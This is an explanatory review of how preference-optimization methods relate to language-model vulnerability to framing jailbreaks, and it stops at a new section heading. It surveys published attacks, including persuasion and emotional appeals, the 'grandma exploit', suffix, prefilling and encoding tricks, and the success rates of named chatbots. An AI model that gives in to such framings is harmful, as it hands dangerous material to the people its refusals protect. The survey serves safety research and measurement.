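# Does the choice of preference-optimization algorithm change how easily a language model gives in to framing attacks?

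## The training methods, the attacks and what a fair comparison needs

Preference optimization is a stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. They then train it to imitate example responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference optimization usually comes next. It uses judgements about which responses are better to make the model more likely to produce responses like the better ones. Developers use it to make models more helpful and to make them refuse requests for dangerous or abusive material.

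Soon after the release of ChatGPT, users were sharing prompts on social media that got past those refusals, and such prompts became known as jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks leave the harmful request unchanged and change only the story around it. Developers can now choose among dozens of preference-optimization algorithms, and some may leave a model more vulnerable to this kind of jailbreak than others. This is hard to test because two models trained with different algorithms usually differ in several other ways.

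### Goal and framing

A prompt has a goal, which is the task the user wants done, and a framing, which is the way the user presents it. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) represents a prompt X as a function of its goal G and framing F, X = S(G, F). A framing attack keeps a harmful goal fixed and changes the framing to make the model comply.

Suppose the operator of a library chatbot has told it not to give away the endings of detective novels. One reader asks who the murderer is. Another asks the same question, but first explains that her late father left her the book with its last pages missing, and that the two of them used to guess the culprit together. The second reader has used an emotional framing, meaning one that appeals to feelings such as grief, fear, pity or urgency. Claims of authority, research purposes and fictional settings are also framings, but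 they need not appeal to any feeling.

Farzam and colleagues borrow the idea from framing theory, which studies how presentation changes people's judgements of the same facts. For example, a treatment with "90% survival" sounds better than one with "10% mortality". In their formula, a task T has benefits r_T and penalties b_T on several considerations, and the framing F gives each consideration a weight ω(F). The language model complies when the weighted sum ω(F)·(r_T − b_T) exceeds a threshold. A framing attack changes the weights and leaves the benefits and penalties the same. The formula is an assumption taken from research on human attitudes, not a finding about what happens inside a language model.

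Other jailbreaks work without a story. A suffix attack appends a string to the request, often gibberish found by automated search. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's response, so that the model continues from apparent agreement. An encoding attack converts the request into a format such as Base64, which turns ordinary text into a run of letters and digits. A framed request, by contrast, reads as a fluent and plausible message, so a filter that looks for odd strings won't flag it.

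The boundaries between these attacks are less clear than the definitions suggest. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families, drawing partly on 1,364 conversations in which 48 students attacked a small Italian and English model. Framing attacks fall mostly into two of these families, one for persuasion (which includes emotion, authority and urgency) and one for impersonation and fictional scenarios. But the paper classes rewording a malicious prompt as encoding and obfuscation, even though rewording, like framing, keeps the prompt's goal and changes its presentation. Experiments on reworded requests are therefore relevant to framing attacks, but they don't establish how a model responds to grief or pity.

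### From preferences to a trained model

We write x for a prompt, y for a response, and π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response y_w (the winner) and a rejected response y_l (the loser).

Most methods rest on an assumption about where such preferences come from, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the chance of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

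$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a coin flip. A gap of 2 gives the better response an 88% chance of winning.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins by fitting a reward model, a separate network that outputs a score, so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible under this formula. The language model then trains against that score. The objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues set it out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), is expected reward minus a penalty:

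$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The reference model π_ref is normally the SFT model from which preference training starts, and β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from it. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data. If the language model moves too far from π_ref, measured reward can rise while true quality falls, which is called reward over-optimization.

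The usual way to maximize this objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO repeatedly samples responses from the current model, scores them with the reward model, and makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Clipping limits how far each update can move the model from its previous version.

The same objective also has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

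Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. So the best model is the reference model with each response scaled up or down by its reward. For a harmful request, if one treats refusing and complying as two single responses, Z(x) drops out of the ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{refuse}|x)}{\pi^*(\text{comply}|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{refuse}|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{comply}|x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,\text{refuse})-r(x,\text{comply})}{\beta}\right)$$

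In the formula, which has no term for PPO, a framing attack could exploit a weakness in the learned reward, in the reference model that training started from, or in both. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the reference model refuses half the time, refusal earns 1 more unit of reward than compliance, and β is 0.5. The trained model then refuses 88% of the time. If a sad story halves the reward gap, refusals fall to 73%. If the story leaves the gap unchanged but makes the reference model refuse only 20% of the time, the trained model's refusals fall to 65%.

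Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from this exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing Z(x) is hopeless in practice, since it runs over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains expresses the probability of each recorded preference through the language model itself. Put the model in training, π_θ, in place of π*, take the negative logarithm, and average over the data. With h(y) as shorthand for the log-ratio log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], the result is the DPO loss:

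$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(1 + e^{-\beta\,(h(y_w)\,-\,h(y_l))}\Big)\Big]$$

Training uses no separate reward model and no sampling. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

In theory, PPO and DPO have the same target. If preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, the data covered every relevant prompt and response, and both procedures reached their optimum, the two trained models would be identical and equally resistant to framing. Any real difference must arise because one of those conditions fails. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes one possible cause. PPO applies the KL penalty throughout training to responses the model is producing, whereas DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimum, not during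 training.

Four relatives of PPO and DPO recur in the experiments.

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. Its squared loss pulls the gap between the two log-ratios in the DPO formula towards a fixed target, 1/(2β), whereas DPO keeps widening the gap. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the reason for the change is that DPO can end up under-regularized and put nearly all its probability on single responses. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains that DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can outweigh the KL term, while IPO maximizes a preference probability, which cannot exceed one.

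Kahneman-Tversky optimization (*KTO*; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on single responses labeled good or bad, rather than on pairs. It compares each response's implicit reward with a reference point estimated from the model's overall drift.

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO; Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) doesn't use a reference model. It trains on the ordinary SFT loss plus a penalty that raises the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, so imitation and preference learning happen in a single stage.

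Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a variant of PPO that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt (64 in that paper), and training rewards each response by how many standard deviations its score lies above the group average. GRPO therefore does not need the "critic", an extra network that PPO uses to estimate how well a response should score.

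### Three choices inside the word "algorithm"

When a paper compares "PPO" with "DPO", each name usually stands for a bundle. The table gives the customary contents.

| Method | One training example | Usual source of responses | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | A prompt, a sampled response and its score | The model in training | Yes |
| GRPO | A prompt and a group of scored responses | The model in training | Originally yes |
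| DPO, IPO | A preference pair | A fixed data set | Yes |
| KTO | A response marked good or bad | A fixed data set | Yes |
| ORPO | A preference pair | A fixed data set | No |

A developer who picks a method chooses a loss, which is the formula that training minimizes. The developer also chooses whether the training responses are on-policy (sampled from the model in training) or off-policy (from anywhere else), and who or what supplies the labels. These choices are bundled together only by custom.

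Ethayarajh and colleagues separated PPO's loss from its sampling by training on a fixed data set, with no fresh samples and no learned reward. They gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected response −1. On models from 1.4 to 13 billion parameters, this version of PPO performed about as well as DPO, judged by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to reference answers. At 30 billion, it performed worse than DPO. The scores measured general quality, with harmlessness as one of three criteria, so they don't show whether either method makes a model more resistant to framing attacks.

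*DeepSeekMath* reports the opposite experiment, which kept the loss fixed and varied the sampling. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model writes several answers to a problem, the developer keeps the correct ones, and the model trains to imitate them. One version sampled all its answers from the initial SFT model, while the on-policy version sampled them from the current model as training progressed. The two performed similarly early in training, but the on-policy version later scored clearly higher on two mathematics benchmarks. Sampling alone can evidently matter a good deal, at least when correct answers are easy to recognize.

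The sampling choice can also hide a choice of reference model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats the source of the compared responses and the reference model as separate inputs to IPO, since a developer can change either one alone. The reference model is also optional in some methods. *Harder Is Better* (2026) notes that later versions of GRPO remove the KL term. Two experiments labelled "GRPO" may therefore differ in whether they include the term that keeps a model close to its starting point.

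AI feedback means that a model, instead of people, supplies the preference labels or writes the preferred responses. It can be used with any of the losses above, although it is often listed beside RLHF and DPO as if it were a rival algorithm. For example, a model can judge pairs of responses against a written rubric, and the resulting labels can train a reward model for PPO or be used directly in DPO. If the AI only labels responses written by the model being trained, only the label source changes, but if it also writes the preferred responses, the data become partly off-policy and a comparison with human feedback varies two things at once.

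### Prompt shift and response shift

Preference data can differ from the prompts and responses that occur when a model is used. Prompt shift means that the test prompts are unlike the training prompts, and response shift means that the training responses are unlike those the model writes.

A framing attack causes prompt shift, meaning that the prompt differs from those used in training. For example, a model trained on thousands of plain harmful requests and refusals may receive a harmful request framed by a story about a bereavement. Most criticism of DPO concerns response shift instead. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found that DPO is sensitive to the gap between the responses in its training data and the model's own. Raheja and Pochhi's survey cites a theoretical result that also concerns responses. Under that result, off-policy methods such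 as DPO need data that cover the responses of every model training might produce, while on-policy reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best model's responses. Neither finding is evidence that DPO handles unfamiliar prompts badly.

On-policy sampling does not fix prompt shift by itself, because sampling new responses to the same plain prompts adds no framed prompts to the training data. PPO and GRPO can train on prompts without ready-made preference pairs, so a developer can easily add framed requests. Whether this helps depends on the reward model. A reward model trained only on plain requests also faces prompt shift, and may give a high score to a response that is kind and fluent but harmful.

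### Two explanations of failed refusals

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed the two standard explanations of why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more than safety training, so a model can understand some kinds of request, most clearly encoded ones, that it never learned to refuse.

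Wei and colleagues tested the explanations by designing attacks based on them. On GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of early 2023, the attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tried, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own safety tests. In some cases they also removed or reversed the element that was supposed to create the conflict, and the attack stopped working, which is stronger evidence for the mechanism than success alone. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the explanations a prominent hypothesis, but says that the specific reasons for failure remain poorly understood.

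Researchers usually classify framing attacks under competing objectives. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts claims of an educational or research purpose in this category, arguing that they stimulate helpfulness and so weaken safety by comparison. An appeal to grief seems to fit there too. But it could equally succeed because safety training included few grieving users, and the success rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

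Neither explanation implicates PPO or DPO in particular. Wei and colleagues say that the problem of competing objectives lies in the optimization objective, so greater scale will not remove it. By this they mean the mixture of aims in training, which a developer can keep while swapping one preference loss for another. Whether objectives compete depends first on how the labels rank a helpful but harmful response against a refusal, and whether safety training generalizes depends first on which prompts it included. The loss could still have an effect, for example by changing how narrowly the model fits the training prompts, but that effect needs to be demonstrated.

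### Measuring the effect of a framing

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests the model complies with, as judged by a person or, more often, another language model. Lower is safer. A fair comparison also needs a measure of over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, alongside every ASR, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless.

The framing effect is the ASR on framed requests minus the ASR on the same requests put plainly. The distinction between the two measures is easiest to see with invented numbers:

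| Invented example | ASR, plain | ASR, framed | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| Model B | 30% | 45% | 15 points |

Model A is safer in both conditions, but framing affects it more. If an experiment reported only framed requests, readers would be right to prefer A but might wrongly conclude that A's algorithm resists framing better.

The comparison also depends on the scale. A looks far worse on relative increase in ASR, which rises fivefold for A and by half for B, but the two are about equal on the share of refusals lost. A refused 95 of 100 plain requests and lost a net 20 of those refusals under framing, while B refused 70 and lost a net 15, about 21% in each case. A model with a plain ASR near zero has more refusals to lose, so an algorithm that lowers plain ASR can increase the framing effect in percentage points without making any single refusal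 more fragile. Anyone comparing algorithms should publish both the plain and the framed ASR, because readers can't work out all of these measures from a single difference.

Attack success rates (ASRs) also depend on how each study measures them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing ASRs. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and they must estimate them accurately (measurement validity). A drug trial that compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another would fail the first condition. Similar comparisons are common in jailbreak research. If one study counts a single attempt per request and another counts a success when any of 20 attempts works, an attack with a 10% chance per attempt scores 10% in the first study and about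 88% in the second, assuming independent attempts.

Validity is a particular concern with emotional framing. A model may write several warm sentences to a grieving user before it declines, and a careless judge may mark that response as compliance. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the judge wrongly counts 2% of refusals as successful attacks on plain requests and 10% on framed ones. A model that never complied would then appear to show a framing effect of 8 percentage points. Checking a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand, separately for each condition, is an easy precaution.

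A fair comparison needs to check for over-refusal by including harmless requests with the same emotional framing as the harmful ones. A model that learns to refuse anything that mentions a death in the family may show no framing effect on harmful requests, and only the harmless requests would show that it refuses those too.

### What an experiment must hold fixed

An experimenter can attribute a difference to the loss only if both runs start from the same model and use the same prompts, responses and labels, and if both trained models are tested with the same requests, framings, judge, system prompt and sampling settings. A comparison of ordinary PPO with ordinary DPO does not meet this standard, because in PPO the model generates its own training responses. The comparison can still help a developer choose between the two methods as a whole, but attributing the result to the loss requires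 extra runs, such as DPO on fresh responses from the current model or PPO on a fixed data set.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares methods on mathematics with a more careful design. Li trained models from one family, Qwen 2.5, using the same code base, optimizer and learning-rate schedule across about 240 runs. The ranking of methods depended on model size. SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, came last of the preference methods at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. In a test of 20 DPO variants, with five random seeds each, none was significantly better than the original after correcting for multiple comparisons. ORPO averaged about 4 points more than DPO, but the difference was not significant. Li also found that a software bug had made supervised and preference runs with different seeds come out identical, which would have made the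 results look far more consistent than they were.

When five methods were used to train 1.5-billion-parameter models, the resulting scores spanned 19.3 percentage points on the school-level problems that supplied the training data, but only 0.54 points on harder competition problems. These results are only loosely comparable to framing attacks, because competition problems test whether a skill has improved, whereas framing attacks test whether a refusal holds under pressure. Still, differences between algorithms may also shrink on framed requests, since those lie outside the training data too.

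Even Li's design has gaps. SFT used model solutions while the preference methods used the model's own attempts, so a difference between them could come from the loss or the data. All methods also shared one learning rate, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO's best learning rate is usually two to ten times DPO's, so sharing a rate can handicap one of the methods. It is better to tune each method with equal effort, then compare models that are similarly helpful or have moved a similar distance from the reference model. Otherwise the experiment may only show that more training produces more refusals.

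Sample size is the last obstacle, and a large one. In the invented example, the framing effects of models A and B differ by 5 points. If each of the four ASRs came from a separate set of 100 requests, the standard error of that difference would be about 8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. For 5 points to equal two standard errors, each ASR would need about 1,100 requests. Giving both models the same requests in both forms usually lowers that number, but accounting for variation between training runs still requires training each model several times.

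## Persuasion and emotional appeals tested on released chatbots

Most measurements of persuasive framing come from chatbots that companies have already released. Experimenters choose the requests and their wording, but they can't change the training, which the developer may never have described. These tests can show that a framing works on a particular model. Researchers have also used them to guess why some models resist. One guess about preference training is that AI feedback makes a chatbot harder to persuade.

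### Forty techniques on five chatbots

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) made that guess in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, after testing 40 persuasion techniques from social science. Three are emotional: positive appeals, negative appeals and storytelling. The others include logic, endorsement by an authority, compliments, time pressure, threats and false information. The paper opens with the "grandma exploit", an emotional appeal that got a chatbot to explain to a Reddit user how to make a bomb.

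The first experiment targeted GPT-3.5, then one of the most widely used models. A language model reworded each of 42 harmful requests, drawn from 14 categories, 20 times with every technique, which gave 33,600 prompts. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. GPT-3.5 refused all 42 requests in their plain form, so the success rate of each technique is also its framing effect.

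Logical appeals and authority endorsements were among the most effective techniques, succeeding more than 60% of the time in some categories, while threats generally did poorly. How well emotional appeals worked relative to other techniques depended on the subject. Negative emotional appeals worked better on requests about political campaigning than on requests about the unauthorized practice of law, while logical appeals worked better on the legal requests. A test that used grief stories on only one kind of request could therefore misjudge how well a model resists emotional framing in general.

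The second experiment compared persuasion with other attacks on five chatbots, using 50 harmful requests. The other attacks included PAIR, which uses a language model to revise a prompt repeatedly, and GCG, which adds an automatically generated suffix to the prompt. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after three rounds.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
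|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 30% | 42% | 54% | 4% | 4% |
| GCG | 16% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

After ten rounds, persuasion reached 92% on Llama 2, 94% on GPT-3.5 and 92% on GPT-4.

These rates are high partly because of how Zeng and colleagues counted. They counted a request as a success if any attempt worked, and three rounds of 40 techniques allowed 120 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of working, a chance of about 1.8% would produce GPT-4's 88%. Zeng and colleagues also report that GPT-4 was easier to persuade than the weaker GPT-3.5, and suggest that more capable models understand persuasion better. After three rounds, though, the two models differed by only one request out of 50.

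No attack succeeded on either Claude model in 6,000 attempts, and the gap between Claude and the other models is far too large to be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues note that Anthropic, Claude's developer, had used reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which they say "may play a pivotal role" in the models' robustness.

### Persuasive requests and their matched controls

Counting an attack as successful if any of many attempts works shows what a persistent attacker can achieve, but it shows little about how much a given framing changes the odds. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) measured that more directly in *Call Me A Jerk*. They tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each prompt asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic.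 Each persuasive prompt had a control prompt of similar length, tone and context without the persuasive element. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

In a larger follow-up study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), the same group asked newer models how to make six regulated substances. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before they answer. Over 126,000 conversations, compliance rose from 35.3% with control prompts to 51.3% with persuasive ones. The table gives control and persuasive rates from both studies.

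| Principle | GPT-4o mini, insult | GPT-4o mini, drug | Three newer models, drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (an expert is involved) | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment (a milder request comes first) | 18.8% → 100% | 0.7% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking (praise) | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity (the user does a favour) | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% | 24% → 31% |
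| Scarcity (time is short) | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% | 23% → 45% |

None of the seven persuasion techniques appeals to grief or pity. Scarcity comes closest to emotional framing because it creates urgency. It had one of the largest effects on GPT-4o mini but one of the smaller effects on the newer models.

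GPT-4o mini explained the same drug synthesis in 0.7% of conversations under one control prompt and in 99.9% under another. Changing supposedly neutral wording therefore moved compliance more than most of the persuasion did, so the size of a framing effect depends heavily on which control prompt the experimenter chose. Meincke and colleagues also found a smaller average effect of persuasion, about 28 percentage points, when they added three more insults and two more drugs. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance in only about half of cases; in the rest, the model was already refusing or complying almost every time.

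In the 2026 study, the team avoided that problem by choosing substances on which the models neither always refused nor always complied. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the 16-point average doesn't carry over to requests that a model almost always refuses. The team also counted partial answers as compliance, according to Dolan (2026) in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*. Two of the researchers told Dolan that compliance plummets when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, so the team had to make some of its framings less obvious. The result therefore describes persuasion adapted to these models, and a clumsier appeal might have backfired.

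### Six open models, and how the measure changes the ranking

*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025) tested the same seven principles on six open-weight models, using 520 harmful requests. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's rates.

| Model | Plain ASR | Persuasive ASR | Difference | Share of refusals lost |
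|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 71.7% | 52 points | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 66.0% | 45 points | 57% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 45.8% | 26 points | 32% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 30.4% | 28 points | 29% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 29.4% | 29 points | 29% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 27.7% | 26 points | 27% |

The differences overstate the effect of a single framing, because the plain request was tried once, while the persuasive column counts a success if any of seven rewordings worked. The paper's measure divides the increase in ASR by the persuasive ASR. By this measure, Phi-4 is the most affected model, at 97%, and Vicuna is one of the least, at 73%, even though persuasion overcame more than twice as large a share of Vicuna's refusals as of Phi-4's.

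Which model looks riskier also depends on how success is judged. The ASRs rely on a search for stock refusal phrases, while a second judge scored how much harmful information each response contained, from 0 to 1. On plain requests, with no persuasion added, Llama 3 had about ten times Gemma's ASR but a lower average information score (0.019 against 0.095).

The six models also responded to different principles. Authority was the most effective principle on Gemma and Phi-4 and the least effective on Llama 3. A developer who tested only appeals to authority would reach the wrong conclusion about which of these models is easiest to persuade.

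Attack success also varies by language. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared ASR for plain and persuasive requests in several languages, and found that persuasion substantially increased it for Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-8B in most languages and categories of harm. A Llama model in the same tests complied with 27% of plain requests in English but more than 60% in Marathi and Punjabi. Translation alone raised its ASR by more than persuasion raised the average ASR in the 2026 study of Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

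### Emotional manipulation against encoding tricks

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between January and May 2025. They altered each prompt in 71 ways and sent the altered prompts to nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. Emotional manipulation succeeded in 4.9% of trials, the highest rate of any alteration, compared with 2.7% for Base64 encoding, a technical trick.

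The 4.9% success rate in *PrompTrend* is far below the 92% that Zeng and colleagues reported, but it is a rate per attempt, and 120 independent attempts at that rate would almost always include a success. Gasmi and colleagues also defined success strictly. Their success rate left out the roughly 45% of all responses that were neither clear refusals nor full compliance, whereas the 2026 persuasion study counted partial answers.

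The paper concludes that psychological attacks dominate technical ones. Its figures support a narrower claim, because 4.9% and 2.7% are the success rates of the best alteration in each category, not category averages. Padding a prompt with harmless text, which makes no emotional appeal, succeeded 4.4% of the time. Each alteration had about 1,800 trials (198 prompts on nine models), so the half-point gap between emotion and padding could easily be chance. Role-play (3.5%) and claims of expertise (3.4%) succeeded less often than padding.

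The starting prompts were also already jailbreaks, so the experiment measured what emotion adds to an existing jailbreak, not to a plain request. Some of the paper's statistics are inconsistent. The overall success rate is 2.0%, but a later table that splits the same prompts by risk gives 11% for the lower-risk group and 17% for the higher-risk group. The paper also reports 892.4 as the result of three different statistical tests. It may well be right to rank emotion above encoding, but its exact rates deserve little weight.

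Giarrusso and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller data set of student attacks on an Italian and English model. The attacks succeeded in 36 of 250 conversations that used persuasion (14.4%), 13 of 139 that used encoding or obfuscation (9.4%) and 7 of 110 that used no technique (6.4%). The difference between persuasion and encoding is small enough to be due to chance. The students often combined techniques, and the persuasion category includes logic, authority and simple repetition as well as emotion.

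### Does AI feedback explain Claude's resistance?

Zeng and colleagues tested five chatbots from only three companies, and only Anthropic was known for AI feedback, so anything else Anthropic did differently could also explain the result. Whatever protected the Claude models seems to have worked against more than persuasion, because they resisted PAIR and GCG almost as completely in the same study. GCG's failure is weak evidence, since the team found its suffixes on open models and reused them on Claude, but PAIR attacked Claude directly. However, Zeng and colleagues note that Claude models were vulnerable to elaborate fictional scenarios, and the attacks by Wei and colleagues succeeded on Claude v1.3 at about the same time.

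A year later, *PrompTrend* found the reverse ranking, with Claude models giving way in 2.5% of trials and OpenAI models in 1.3%. Emotional manipulation succeeded 11.2% of the time on Claude 4 Sonnet. Gasmi and colleagues ask whether Constitutional AI, Anthropic's form of AI feedback, might itself create "exploitable empathy patterns". Researchers have thus offered the same training method as a possible explanation for both unusual resistance and unusual weakness. Meincke and colleagues suggest that human feedback makes models easier to persuade, because human raters reward polite and cooperative answers. These explanations are plausible, but none of the experiments varied the feedback, so none tests them.

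Models from a single developer can differ as much as models from rival developers. *PrompTrend* reports attack success rates from 0.9% on Claude Haiku to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested nine current models on a sales technique in which someone makes a large request, waits for the refusal, and then asks for less. Claude Opus 5 granted 29.3% of the smaller requests when they came alone and 65.8% after it had refused a larger one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate fell from 29.8% to 13.8%. If Anthropic used AI feedback to train both models, AI feedback alone can't explain their opposite reactions.

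Jordan's requests were for critical opinions about institutions and were not harmful. On requests that the models had refused in public tests of safety and over-refusal, the technique produced no significant gain on any model, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13 points. The result is therefore a reason to be careful about generalizing from one Claude model to another, but it provides little evidence about how either would respond to an emotionally framed harmful request.

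### What else differs between released models

Training data is the most obvious alternative explanation. If Anthropic had included more requests wrapped in stories, its models would have faced less prompt shift in Zeng's experiment, regardless of who or what supplied the labels. Developers also hire people to attack their models before release (red-teaming) and can train on the results. They can respond to published attacks too. GCG's suffixes worked on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5 and none of those to GPT-4, and Zeng and colleagues think OpenAI had probably added protections after the attack became public. Zeng and colleagues also told OpenAI and Meta about their own attack before publishing it, so later models from those companies may resist it for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

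Zeng and colleagues trained the program that reworded requests on prompts that had already worked against GPT-3.5. This may have made the attack more effective against GPT-3.5, and perhaps against GPT-4 from the same company, than against Claude. A fair comparison would require equal effort to adapt the attack to each model.

System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer or operator puts before a conversation, can change a model's resistance to persuasion without any training. When Zeng and colleagues added a sentence telling the model that it was not easily persuaded, the attack success rate after ten rounds fell from 92% to 38% on GPT-4 and from 94% to 12% on GPT-3.5. GPT-4's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 8.97 to 8.85. Two copies of the same model can therefore differ by 54 points, and anyone who compares two companies' chatbots without knowing their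 system prompts could mistake such a difference for an effect of preference training.

Companies may also run separate filters that block a request or a response. The user sees a refusal whether it comes from the filter or the language model, but a filter's refusal is not evidence of what the model learned from preferences. Jordan recorded these blocks separately and recommends that refusal tests do so routinely. Jordan also notes that eight of the nine model names did not refer to a fixed version, so the company could change the model without changing its name, and a repeat of the experiment might test a different model.

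Size and training recipe are harder to account for because companies often don't publish them. "AI feedback" may be only one of several training stages, and outsiders can't tell how much of a model's safety training came from it. Zeng and colleagues give a helpfulness score for GPT-4 but not for Claude, so part of Claude's 0% could also come from refusing too readily in general.

Even without these problems, the comparison would only test where the preference labels come from, since AI feedback works with any preference-optimization algorithm. If AI feedback did protect Claude, that would help a developer decide who should judge the responses, but not which loss to train with.

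### What comparisons of released models can establish

In the 2026 study, all seven persuasion principles raised compliance on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. None of the three companies' training methods, whatever they were, made a model immune to persuasion. If Anthropic used AI feedback to train Haiku 4.5, that feedback did not make the model immune, though it might have reduced the effect.

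Comparisons within one model are also much safer than comparisons between models. When the same version of a chatbot receives a plain request and a framed one, its training, size and filters are the same, so the wording must explain any difference beyond chance. But rewording may also change what is being requested. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, and had them rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models then answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. A persuasive rewording that drifts from instructions towards explanation could succeed for this reason alone, not because of its emotional story. Judging each response against the original request, as Zeng and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

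Open models are easier to compare with one another than closed ones. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam ran all six of theirs on local machines, where no company's hidden filters could affect the results, and the developers of several have described their preference training. Meta used PPO for the chat version of Llama 2, and Microsoft used DPO for Phi-4. Persuasion succeeded on 27.7% of requests to Llama 2 and 29.4% of requests to Phi-4. These rates are close, but the two models also differ in their data, age and developer, and any of these differences could have hidden a real effect of the algorithm.

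## PPO and DPO trained on the same safety preferences

Training one model on one set of preferences with both PPO and DPO is a more direct test than comparing Llama 2 with Phi-4. Xu and colleagues did this in 2024, and they also proved a theorem about the models each method can produce. Their safety experiments used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Because these models are old, the results help compare the two methods but are weak evidence of how safe either would make a current model.

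### What the DPO loss permits

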